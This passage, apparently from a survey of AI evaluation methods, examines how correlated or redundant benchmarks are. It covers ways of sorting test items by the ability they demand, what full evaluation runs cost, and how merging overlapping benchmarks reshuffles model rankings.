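| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.860 | 0.801 | 0.773 |
| ERQA and MindCube | 0.656 | 0.613 | 0.658 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial-Bench | 0.729 | 0.197 | −0.095 |
| ERQA and CV-Bench | 0.725 | 0.243 | −0.055 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | 0.002 | −0.363 | −0.425 |

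ERQA's original correlation with EmbSpatial-Bench is higher than its correlation with MindCube. Controlling for general ability reverses this order, because the correlation with EmbSpatial-Bench almost disappears while the correlation with MindCube barely changes.

The formula for partial correlation explains the difference. If two benchmarks correlate at $r$ with each other and both correlate at $c$ with general ability, their residuals correlate at about

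$$\frac{r - c^2}{1 - c^2}.$$

A fall from 0.73 to 0.20 implies a $c$ of about 0.81. For the two pointing benchmarks, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, the fall from 0.86 to 0.80 implies a $c$ of only about 0.54. So general ability predicts how well a model points much less well, and the two pointing benchmarks must correlate for some other reason.

Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that these two benchmarks measure the same specific ability. That may well be right, but they are also the only two of the twelve that require image coordinates rather than multiple-choice answers. A model that had never learned to give coordinates would do badly on both, however well it understood the scene.

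Evidence from the questions themselves agrees with the scores. *A2Eval* (Zhang et al.) used embeddings of the text and images to compare benchmarks by the meaning of their items, and found RefSpatial and Where2Place about 91% similar. This figure measures resemblance, so it doesn't mean that 91% of the questions are copies. General ability can't have inflated it, because the calculation doesn't use model scores. But the embeddings could be picking up that both benchmarks ask for a location, so the similarity may come from the answer format. The explanation hardly matters to someone deciding whether to run both tests on current models, since the second adds little either way.

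The negative correlation between VSI-Bench and BLINK is harder to interpret. It suggests that, among models of equal general ability, those that reason better about video tend to be worse at comparing images. This trade-off would have been hidden in the original data because general ability raises both scores. But this is one pair picked out of 66, so the correlation could be partly due to chance.

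The subtraction may also leave in some general ability and remove some physical skill. The nine general measures have many gaps, which Navasardyan and Davtyan filled with estimates, and errors in those estimates would leave some general ability in the residuals. Some physical skill may be removed because a test like Video-MME probably requires some spatial understanding. The results for the 32 models with better data are reassuring about the gaps, but not about the loss of physical skill.

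### How the choice of models changes the answer

Correlations tend to be higher in a more varied group of models. Suppose general strength has a variance of $V$ across the models, and each of two benchmarks also depends on its own unrelated ability with a variance of 1. The benchmarks then correlate at $V/(V+1)$. In a group that runs from very weak to very strong models, $V$ might be 4, giving a correlation of 0.8. Among models of similar strength, $V$ might be 0.25, and the same two benchmarks would correlate at 0.2.

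The correlation between two benchmarks sometimes even changes sign depending on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR across the Open LLM Leaderboard, but −0.64 (95% interval −0.71 to −0.54) in a selected group of 188 models. That group contained the models with public scores for each subtask, so well-known models were over-represented.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, but their figures suggest that size explains only part of it. Controlling for size among the models whose size they could determine lowered the full leaderboard's correlation to 0.32 and left the correlation in the group of 188 at −0.63. The two correlations therefore have opposite signs even among models of comparable size.

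Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or training style also plays a part. Selection alone can create a negative correlation. If models tend to become well known by being very good at either mathematics or long stories, well-known models that are weak at one will usually be strong at the other, even if the two abilities are unrelated across all models.

All 15 of the leaderboard's benchmark pairs had positive correlations in the full group of models, but six had clearly negative ones in the selected group. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro was 0.96 in both. A correlation that holds after such a change of models is much better evidence of redundancy than one measured in a single convenient group.

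The rise in effective dimensionality among the leaderboard's strongest models also looks real. Sha and Zhao compared the upper-middle and top groups directly and estimated it at 1.60 and 2.68, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.35 for the difference. They suspect that developers of the best models had different priorities, such as reasoning, knowledge or following instructions. Whatever the cause, two benchmarks that looked interchangeable in the middle of the leaderboard could still separate the models at the top.

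### Two tests that disagree

Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* applies the objection to four benchmarks of paid work and tool use (GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking). It tests whether they measure something that the other eight benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard don't. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and ran two kinds of test, which led to different conclusions.

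The structural test checks whether the four benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu first removed the effect of release date from every score, since newer models are better at most things. Kearns had earlier made a similar correction for model size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lowered the mean correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. That correction is harder to make for leading models, because their makers rarely publish model sizes.

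In a three-factor model, correcting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so it is compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept only one reasoning setting per AI model, the drop was 24.1 points.

Even after the correction, only one factor was larger than random data would produce, so by the rule set in advance, the work benchmarks had no factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four work benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But that factor wasn't specific to paid work, because Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a test of broad knowledge also loaded mainly on it.

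In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the work benchmarks slightly better than a plain average did, but only with linear methods. With ridge regression, using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error on standardized scores by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

The tests give different results mainly because the structural one is much less sensitive. Before the date correction, the first eigenvalue was so large that the other eleven summed to only 2.47. To count as real, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, nearly two-thirds of that sum, but its eigenvalue was only 0.91. A second ability could easily exist and improve predictions without passing that threshold.

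But the better predictions don't show that the work benchmarks measure a distinct ability. The three factors helped slightly more with the other eight benchmarks, where they reduced error by an average of 0.048. Zhu also hid only one work benchmark at a time, so the other three could still help predict it. Hiding all four together would be a stronger test, as Zhu acknowledges. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these twelve benchmarks contain more than one kind of information, but that the extra information isn't specific to the work benchmarks.

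### Giving every model the same preparation

Models may also rank differently on two benchmarks because some were trained for one of them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference in training. They fine-tuned 61 models on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on that benchmark.

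The average Kendall's tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. One of the largest changes was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

The tau between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 before the training to 0.84 after it, so much of their apparent difference came from the models' unequal preparation. But agreement between different categories of benchmark also rose, often almost to the level within categories. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that two benchmarks test the same ability, since benchmarks in areas as different as medicine and commonsense reasoning can also agree closely.

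A likelier reason is that the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. With a 200-fold difference in size, general strength should account for most of the differences in scores once unequal practice is removed, and the first component did rise with the computing power used in the models' original training. The experiment is weaker evidence about leading models of similar strength. It also measures what models could do after extra training, whereas many users need to know how a model performs as it is.

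Fine-tuning also has a practical weakness: the result depends on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on each of four datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct answer. It then trains on the benchmark's other questions without seeing their answers, and is rewarded for whichever answer it gives most often.

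After this preparation, the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA became much more alike. Wang and Heckel also compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. Before the preparation, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average, and afterward that lead almost vanished. Versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage, so equal preparation did not erase every difference.

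### Low correlations and noise

A low correlation is no better as proof that two benchmarks test different abilities. Random error pulls correlations towards zero. If two benchmarks have *reliabilities* $R_x$ and $R_y$, meaning the shares of their variance that aren't random error, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

Two tests of exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.5, would correlate at only 0.5.

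Subtracting general ability makes this worse, since it removes real differences between models but not the error. ERQA has 400 questions, and chance in their selection can explain about 8% of the variance in its scores. If general ability accounts for two-thirds of the variance, as the $c$ of 0.81 implies, this error makes up about a quarter of the residual. EmbSpatial-Bench has 3,640 questions and very little error of this kind. Correcting for the error in both benchmarks raises their residual correlation from 0.20 to only about 0.23, so a shortage of questions can't explain why their agreement fell so much.

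The choice of models can also make a low correlation misleading. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and MMLU-Pro, and infers that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But in the same paper, one component explains 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on HumanEval, MMLU and three other benchmarks, which implies an average correlation of almost 0.9. MMLU-Pro is the harder successor to MMLU, so it would be strange if HumanEval correlated strongly with MMLU but not at all with MMLU-Pro. The reason may be that most models with MMLU-Pro scores are newer ones, whose HumanEval scores are too close together for their order to mean much.

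Navasardyan and Davtyan say that measuring the noise from inconsistent testing would require testing the same models repeatedly with different prompts, random seeds and rules for reading the answers. Published reports on physical AI don't include such data, so nobody yet knows how much of the apparent uniqueness of BLINK or RealWorldQA would remain without that noise.

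## How are questions from different benchmarks sorted by the ability they test?

Scores on different questions can correlate because the questions test the same ability or just because some models are stronger overall, so scores alone aren't enough to determine which questions belong together. Another option is to sort questions by what they require, and the simplest way is to label whole benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 635 benchmarks at least one of 18 category tags. These tags help people search a catalogue, but they are too coarse for merging benchmarks, because a single benchmark often tests several abilities, as MathVista does.

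To sort individual questions by ability, researchers need a list of abilities (A2Eval uses eight) and a way to match questions to it. They have done this by grouping benchmark descriptions by meaning, and by rating how much of each ability a question requires.

### Grouping by meaning

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *RepBench*, took their list of abilities from the benchmark literature itself:

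1. They collected 13,427 papers about benchmarks and extracted 14,896 mentions of what a benchmark measures.
2. They converted each name and definition into an embedding, linked names with a similarity of at least 0.90, and treated each linked group as one concept. This left 9,576 concepts.
3. They sorted the concepts into 200 clusters with *k-means*. This algorithm assigns each concept to the nearest of 200 centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
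4. A language model named and defined each cluster, flagged concepts that didn't fit, and considered merging clusters whose centres had a similarity of at least 0.80.
5. A final audit checked whether each cluster was a real target of measurement or just a by-product of how people run tests. Independent votes settled the disputed cases.

The result was 182 categories in 13 families, such as reasoning, coding and safety.

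The threshold of 0.90 can still merge items that are less similar than that. If A and B have a similarity of 0.90, and so do B and C, all three become one concept, even though A and C may have a similarity of only 0.62. The total of 182 depends heavily on the choice of 200 clusters in step 3. Starting with 50 would have produced a coarser list and starting with 500 a finer one, so 182 is not an estimate of how many abilities benchmarks test.

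Li and colleagues then looked for public datasets to match the 94 categories that text alone can test. A language model proposed the matches, and an automatic check flagged 64 of the 378 matches for human review. The reviewers removed 25, including one that paired a mathematics competition with "creative divergent ideation". The final collection has 44,387 texts from 337 datasets, with at least two datasets for each category.

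This method labels whole datasets, and each text inherits its dataset's label. For example, a GSM8K question about the change from buying a pen and some paper has the label "uncertainty metacognition" (knowing how sure to be). GSM8K may be useful for checking whether a model knows when it is wrong, but this question requires only arithmetic. Picking single items by these labels would therefore turn up some that don't test the labelled ability.

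Li and colleagues built RepBench for *representation engineering*, not for merging benchmarks. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a concept, such as refusing a request. They can then monitor the model by measuring such a pattern, or steer it by adding or removing the pattern. Researchers usually write their own example texts to find these patterns, but RepBench provides public benchmark questions instead. In one test, a refusal pattern found with RepBench's texts could switch refusals on or off for 82–91% of prompts, compared with 99–100% for a pattern found with the original, purpose-made texts.

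### Rating what each item demands

The other approach gives every question a profile of the demands it makes. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics, each rating how much of one thing a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions for every level. Eleven of the scales are for cognitive abilities, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a task is and how long it takes. For example, a question with ten simple additions takes longer and leaves more room for mistakes than a question with one, but it demands no more quantitative reasoning.

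An earlier scheme by Songül Tolan and colleagues recorded only whether a task needed an ability, not how much of it. The graded version appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a level for each item. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

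The ratings also predict how models do, which is more telling than agreement between people and GPT-4o, since agreement shows only that they read the rubrics in the same way. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of 15 models to predict whether the model would get an item right, using the item's ratings and how easy the answer was to guess. They measured the chance that the classifier ranks a random item the model got right above a random item it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model that they trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones.

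*Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these scales to choose a small set of test questions. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted the method to estimate which kinds of work suit an AI system. They wrote new rubrics for 18 abilities that most jobs draw on, such as planning, working memory and *theory of mind* (reasoning about what others believe and want).

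Their test set has 19,535 items from 22 benchmarks. To choose how many to take from each, they rated a sample of 200 items per dataset. They then aimed for a mix of demand levels weighted 70% toward the distribution in the samples and 30% toward an even spread, so that the test set would keep rare, demanding items.

GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated every item separately. Their agreement varied greatly between abilities:

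| Ability | Rank correlation between raters | Ratings within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.81 | 88% |
| Spatial reasoning and navigation | 0.72 | 89% |
| Planning | 0.53 | 89% |
| Working memory | 0.39 | 77% |
| Mental simulation | 0.38 | 78% |
| Attention and inhibitory control (dropped) | 0.09 | 79% |
| Prospective memory (dropped) | −0.03 | 82% |

Prunty and colleagues dropped the two abilities with almost no correlation and averaged the two models' ratings for the other 16. They point out that even where the correlation was low, the two ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. This is weak evidence of reliability, because the two dropped abilities did just as well by that measure. Most ratings are low, so the two models' ratings can easily be within one level of each other even if they rank the items' difficulty differently. The ratings for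 theory of mind look dependable, but those for working memory and mental simulation look much less so.

### Why Prunty and colleagues merged abilities

Demanding items tend to need many abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell from a model's results which ability it lacks. In the simplest version of the statistical model that Prunty and colleagues use, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the average gap between the model's abilities and the item's demands. If an item needs two abilities, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and demands the same amount $D$ of both, then

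$$\text{log-odds} = \alpha + \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2} - D,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. A model with abilities of 3 and 1 has the same chance of success as one with 2 and 2. If the two demands are equal on every item, no amount of testing can tell these models apart.

Prunty and colleagues compared the ratings for each pair of abilities and merged abilities whose ratings rose and fell together, using a correlation of about 0.5 as the cut-off. This reduced the 16 abilities to eight. Language, semantic memory (remembering facts), episodic memory (remembering events) and object permanence stayed separate. Theory of mind and the perception of emotions became "social cognition", while planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning formed another group.

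Spatial reasoning and procedural memory are different abilities, but they were grouped together because these 22 benchmarks seldom require one without the other, as Prunty and colleagues acknowledge. New items that require only one of them could justify separating them again.

Demand ratings also place almost every item under more than one ability. All 19,535 items require some language and 99% require some semantic memory, while only 42% require social cognition. Someone who wants a thousand "language items" therefore has to set a minimum for how much language an item requires and a maximum for how much it requires of other abilities.

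### One item sorted both ways

One text in RepBench comes from a dataset of short stories about people and objects. In it, Jayden and Hunter are in a bathroom with a banana in the red bathtub. Jayden moves the banana to the green bathtub, and Hunter leaves. The model has to judge whether it follows that Jayden will look for the banana in the green bathtub.

Grouping by meaning puts this item under "theory of mind reasoning", because that is what the dataset is meant to test. Every story in the dataset gets the same label.

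The rubric from Prunty and colleagues classifies the item differently. Level 0 is for tasks in which nobody's beliefs matter, and level 1 is for mental states that are direct and obvious, with no hidden beliefs. Jayden moved the banana and knows where it is, so a rater would probably choose level 1. Level 0 would also be defensible, since a model could answer just by keeping track of the banana. The item would also get low ratings for language and working memory, and 0 for the perception of emotions.

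Now suppose Hunter had left before Jayden moved the banana, and the question was where Hunter would look. Hunter would still believe the banana was in the red bathtub. The Sally–Anne test, a well-known test of whether children understand false beliefs, has this structure. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the question about Hunter might be level 4 on their scale for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The two banana stories share most of their words and would have the same dataset label, but only the second tests theory of mind.

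Merging abilities blurs this difference. Prunty and colleagues rate an item's demand for social cognition by averaging its ratings for theory of mind and the perception of emotions. With a 4 for theory of mind and a 0 for the perception of emotions, the false-belief story would get a 2, the same as a story with a 2 for both.

### Comparing labels with how models behave

However carefully someone assigns labels, models may not treat the categories as different. Sha and Zhao tested this on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), whose 20 categories all involve calling software functions. They correlated the scores of 109 models for each pair of categories and grouped the categories that ranked models alike. They found seven groups, although the sizes they list add up to only 19 categories:

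- choosing or combining several functions (six categories)
- conversations with several turns (five)
- simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript (three)
- web search (two)
- sensitivity to format (one)
- irrelevance detection, or noticing that no available function fits (one)
- "live" irrelevance (one)

Scores in the three programming languages correlate at up to 0.84, although the languages look like different skills. The two irrelevance categories fall into separate groups despite their similar names. Models that do well on live irrelevance tend to do worse in most other categories, perhaps because a model that calls functions readily does better in those categories but also calls functions when it shouldn't. The number of groups, seven, is partly a choice, since it depends on how similar two categories must be to share a group.

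Taking an equal number of items from each category would produce an unbalanced set, because the six categories about several functions would supply 30% of the items and sensitivity to format only 5%.

The effect is larger with MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects have an average correlation of 0.95, with mathematics and physics reaching 0.99. Suppose a suite gives equal weight to each of the 14 subjects and to one planning test, which correlates at 0.3 with every subject. The overall average would correlate at 0.97 with each subject but at only 0.37 with planning, so the suite's ranking would be almost entirely an MMLU-Pro ranking even though the labels are weighted equally. If the 14 subjects were merged into one category that counted as much as planning, the average would correlate at 0.78 with each subject and 0.81 with planning.

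The subject labels are still useful in a profile, for example to someone choosing a model for legal work. But having the same number of items per label doesn't ensure that each ability has an equal influence on the result.

A single label can also cover several abilities. BigCodeBench's tasks all count as practical coding, but their results have about eight significant components. A sampling plan that treated "coding" as one category could miss some of this variety.

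Dividing the tasks by topic would not help much. Sha and Zhao found an effective dimensionality of about 18 for 100 tasks that all used one software library, pandas, and about 19 for tasks from seven libraries. The value fell to about 10 when they picked the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of success and failure. The tasks' libraries, difficulty and solution length explained only 10.6% of the variation in how strongly two tasks correlate.

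Sha and Zhao attribute the other 89% to the logical structure of the tasks, such as the algorithms they require, but did not measure that structure. Some of the 89% must also come from luck on single tasks. The experiment does show that the obvious labels for a coding task are a poor guide to which other tasks it resembles in practice.

Li and colleagues averaged the internal activity that texts from each RepBench category produced in 12 language models, clustered the averages, and compared the clusters with their 13 families. The agreement was only 0.05 to 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Mathematical, coding and multilingual categories often formed their own areas, but reasoning, factual, social and safety categories were mixed together.

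This is weaker evidence against the labels than the comparison of scores, because internal activity depends on a text's wording as well as the ability it requires. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used half of a category's datasets to pick out the same category from the other half, with 94 categories to choose from. Comparing internal activity gave the right match 12.0% of the time, and comparing words and word pairs gave it 10.1% of the time.

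### What the maps show to be missing

Sorting items also shows which abilities are tested by few items or none. In the 20 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues rated, most items required neither understanding other minds nor spatial reasoning. Only about 300 of the 16,108 items were useful for estimating how well a model understands other minds.

Demand ratings can also show missing levels of difficulty. None of the 19,535 items that Prunty and colleagues used reached level 5 on any of the eight merged abilities, and few reached level 4. They attribute this to their choice of benchmarks. Averaging ratings across several abilities must also have removed some high values, so the shortage of hard items may be less severe than it looks.

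A list of abilities compiled from benchmark papers cannot include one that no benchmark claims to test. Finding such gaps requires a list from another source. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) uses the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine *propensities*, or behavioural tendencies, that developers should consider when they assess severe risks from general-purpose AI.

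The researchers took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks: MMLU, BBH, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, BBQ (a test of social bias) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each question by which of the 22 categories it tested, and a question could fall into several.

| Category in the code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
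| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Processing several kinds of media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
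| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The five zeros matter because consolidation can only reuse existing questions. Even a well-balanced merger of these six benchmarks would contain no questions on evading human oversight.

The large counts are less reliable than the zeros. More than 80% of the questions under hallucination come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination. MMLU also supplies 6,649 of the questions under "several kinds of media", although nearly all of these are pure text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. The study's total of 115,700 MMLU questions is also much larger than the official test, which has about 14,000, mostly because it includes a large set of practice questions that is distributed with the test but isn't used in scoring.

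Gemini's labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But a sample that small probably contained none of the 17 questions about weapons, so it couldn't show whether Gemini had missed others like them. MMLU has entire subjects on virology and computer security, and under a broader reading of the categories, more than 16 of its questions would have counted as relevant to weapons and more than 29 to cyberattacks.

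The choice of benchmarks also affects the gaps. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, although coding tests are clearly relevant to automated AI research. They also left out SecureBio, even though their survey found that both OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The count of 17 questions about weapons therefore covers only six general benchmarks in 2025 and is a poor guide to how much developers test for that risk.

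## What does pooling overlapping benchmarks cost, and how does it change rankings?

Every item in a suite costs money to run, even if it adds nothing new. Overlap also gives more weight in the final ranking to abilities that several benchmarks test.

### The price of a full run

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published costs of testing one model or agent. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

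| Evaluation | What one run includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 42 sets of text tasks | $85–$10,926 in usage fees |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software issues | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Tasks for AI assistants | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because the cost depends on the model's prices, the software around it and how long it runs. A more expensive run doesn't necessarily score higher. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

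The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 (roughly $4,400 per model) to run nine models on nine agent benchmarks. That covered only one run of each benchmark, and agents are inconsistent. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed on all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, and money spent on duplicate benchmarks can't go toward those repeat runs.

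General suites for leading models are expensive too. In June 2026, a full run of the ten-test Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that about $2,200 of the Fable 5 total went on one test, Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis leaves repeated runs out of its totals, so its actual spending is higher.

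Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cost of $3.26 per task for GPT-6 Astra in September. By November the cost had risen to $6.24, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, although OpenAI's prices per token were the same. The most likely reason is that Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests with longer ones. The model produced 54.3 million output tokens on the November suite, which would cost about $2,700 before counting the input.

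Much of the spending on text benchmarks is avoidable. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and reports that fewer than 20% of the items in GSM8K, MMLU and LongBench can give results close to those of the full set. Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink. Hugging Face estimates possible savings of 100 to 200 times for text benchmarks, but only 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks. For agents, dropping a whole redundant benchmark may therefore save more than removing items from each one.

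Removing overlap doesn't always shrink a suite much, though. The physical-AI suite that Navasardyan and Davtyan studied has 34,737 questions, excluding VSI-Bench. Dropping the larger benchmark from each of the two substitute pairs would remove 3,840 of them, or 11%. MindCube alone has 21,154 questions, and it isn't a close substitute for any of the other benchmarks. The stronger reason to deal with overlap in this suite is its effect on the ranking.

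### Counting one ability twice

Suppose a suite has one planning test and two pointing tests that measure the same ability. Model A is better at pointing, and model B is better at planning.

| Model | Pointing 1 | Pointing 2 | Planning | Plain average | Average with pointing merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 80 | 66.7 | 70 |

Model A leads on the plain average. Merging the two pointing tests into one score puts B ahead, although neither model's answers have changed.

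If pointing has weight $w$ and planning has weight $1-w$, A leads when

$$80w + 50(1-w) > 60w + 80(1-w),$$

which means that $w$ must be above 0.6. The plain average gives pointing a weight of two-thirds, and the merged version gives it a half. Neither weight is correct in itself. A company whose robots mostly pick items from shelves might reasonably want pointing to count for two-thirds or more, but it should choose that weight deliberately rather than inherit it from the number of pointing tests.

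A simple union counts each item equally, which changes the abilities' weights again and makes the winner depend on how many questions each benchmark happens to have. If the three tests had as many items as Where2Place (100), RefSpatial-Bench (200) and ERQA (400), pointing would get 43% of the weight and B would lead by 71.4 to 62.9. If there were only 100 planning items, pointing would get 75% of the weight and A would lead by 72.5 to 65.

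The same thing would happen in the physical-AI suite. In a plain average of its twelve benchmarks, the two pointing benchmarks get about 17% of the weight. In a union of the eleven benchmarks other than VSI-Bench, they would supply less than 1% of the items and MindCube 61%.

### How far real rankings move

To test the effect of double counting, Navasardyan and Davtyan ranked their 51 models by plain average, then ranked them again after replacing each of the two substitute pairs with the mean of its scores. Twenty-two models moved by three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, while GPT-4o rose nine and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight. The models that rose tended to be weak at pointing compared with their other abilities.

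The pointing tests affect the original average more than their two shares suggest, because models' scores on them are unusually spread out. The standard deviations are 18.1 and 19.8 points, compared with 8.0 and 6.1 for the other substitute pair, EmbSpatial-Bench and CV-Bench. A model that is one standard deviation above average on both pointing tests gains

$$\frac{18.1+19.8}{12} \approx 3.2$$

points in the overall average. The same relative lead on EmbSpatial-Bench and CV-Bench is worth only 1.2 points. Merging both pairs reduces these advantages to about 1.9 and 0.7 points. Standardizing the scores first would also have reduced the influence of pointing, even without a merger.

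Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present the merged ranking as the correct one, since merging is itself a choice. It is also unclear how much of the movement comes from redundancy, because merging two unrelated pairs of benchmarks would change the weights too, and models with similar averages can easily swap places. Still, the result shows that a model's rank can depend heavily on which abilities a suite tests twice.

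Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks and recalculated the ranking of all 4,576 models each time. When every combination of weights was equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once.

Nobody would choose some of those combinations, such as giving almost all the weight to a single benchmark. When the weights stayed fairly close to equal, mostly between 12% and 21% each, the leader changed in 12% of trials. With very uneven weights, it changed in 63%. The lower rate is probably the best guide to how often the leader would change if reasonable people disagreed about the weights, and it is still high for a ranking whose first place attracts so much attention.

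Sha and Zhao also removed MMLU-Pro, which ranks models almost exactly as BBH does. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.946, so about 97% of model pairs stayed in the same order. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

Dropping a redundant benchmark can change the ranking because it changes the weights, even though it loses little information. The ability that BBH and MMLU-Pro share had two-sixths of the weight before MMLU-Pro was removed and one-fifth after, while each of the other four benchmarks went from one-sixth to one-fifth. Doubling the weight of BBH after dropping MMLU-Pro would probably have kept the ranking much closer to the original. Anyone who shortens a suite therefore has to decide whether to preserve the old weights or correct them.

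Choosing the subset of benchmarks that best reproduces the full ranking tends to preserve its double counting. Sha and Zhao tried every set of four benchmarks, and the closest match to the full ranking contained both BBH and MMLU-Pro, along with IFEval and MATH. Its tau was 0.943, compared with 0.764 for the worst set. When they kept only the three benchmarks that overlapped least (IFEval, MATH and MuSR), tau was 0.837 and only five of the original top ten remained. The lower tau doesn't make the three-benchmark ranking worse, because the full ranking counts one ability twice.

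Changes to a suite can affect the newest models too. When GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis (2026) then dropped GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, and added tests of office work and long documents. In a further revision, it added Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with a weight of 10%. On September 9, Astra was six points ahead of Sol and tied for first place. Its 19-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would account for about two of those six points.

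These revisions replaced tests instead of merging duplicates, and harder tests may well measure leading models better. But the difference between Astra's new score and Sol's old one would partly reflect the change in the suite, not just the difference between the models.

The current index limits double counting by assigning weights to categories first, then to the tests within them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sorts nine tests into knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and each category counts for 25% of the total. Knowledge work has three tests and the other categories have two each, but the extra test doesn't give knowledge work more weight.

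The categories can still overlap. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a coding test with a weight of 10%, and Terminal-Bench-Science is a science test with a weight of 15%. Both require a model to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. If the same models do well on both for that reason, terminal skill has 25% of the total weight. Only the models' scores can show whether this happens.

### The limit on what an average can represent

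The model with the highest plain average on the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked only 441st out of 4,576 on MATH. An average can poorly reflect the benchmarks that go into it, and Sha and Zhao prove a limit on how well it can reflect them.

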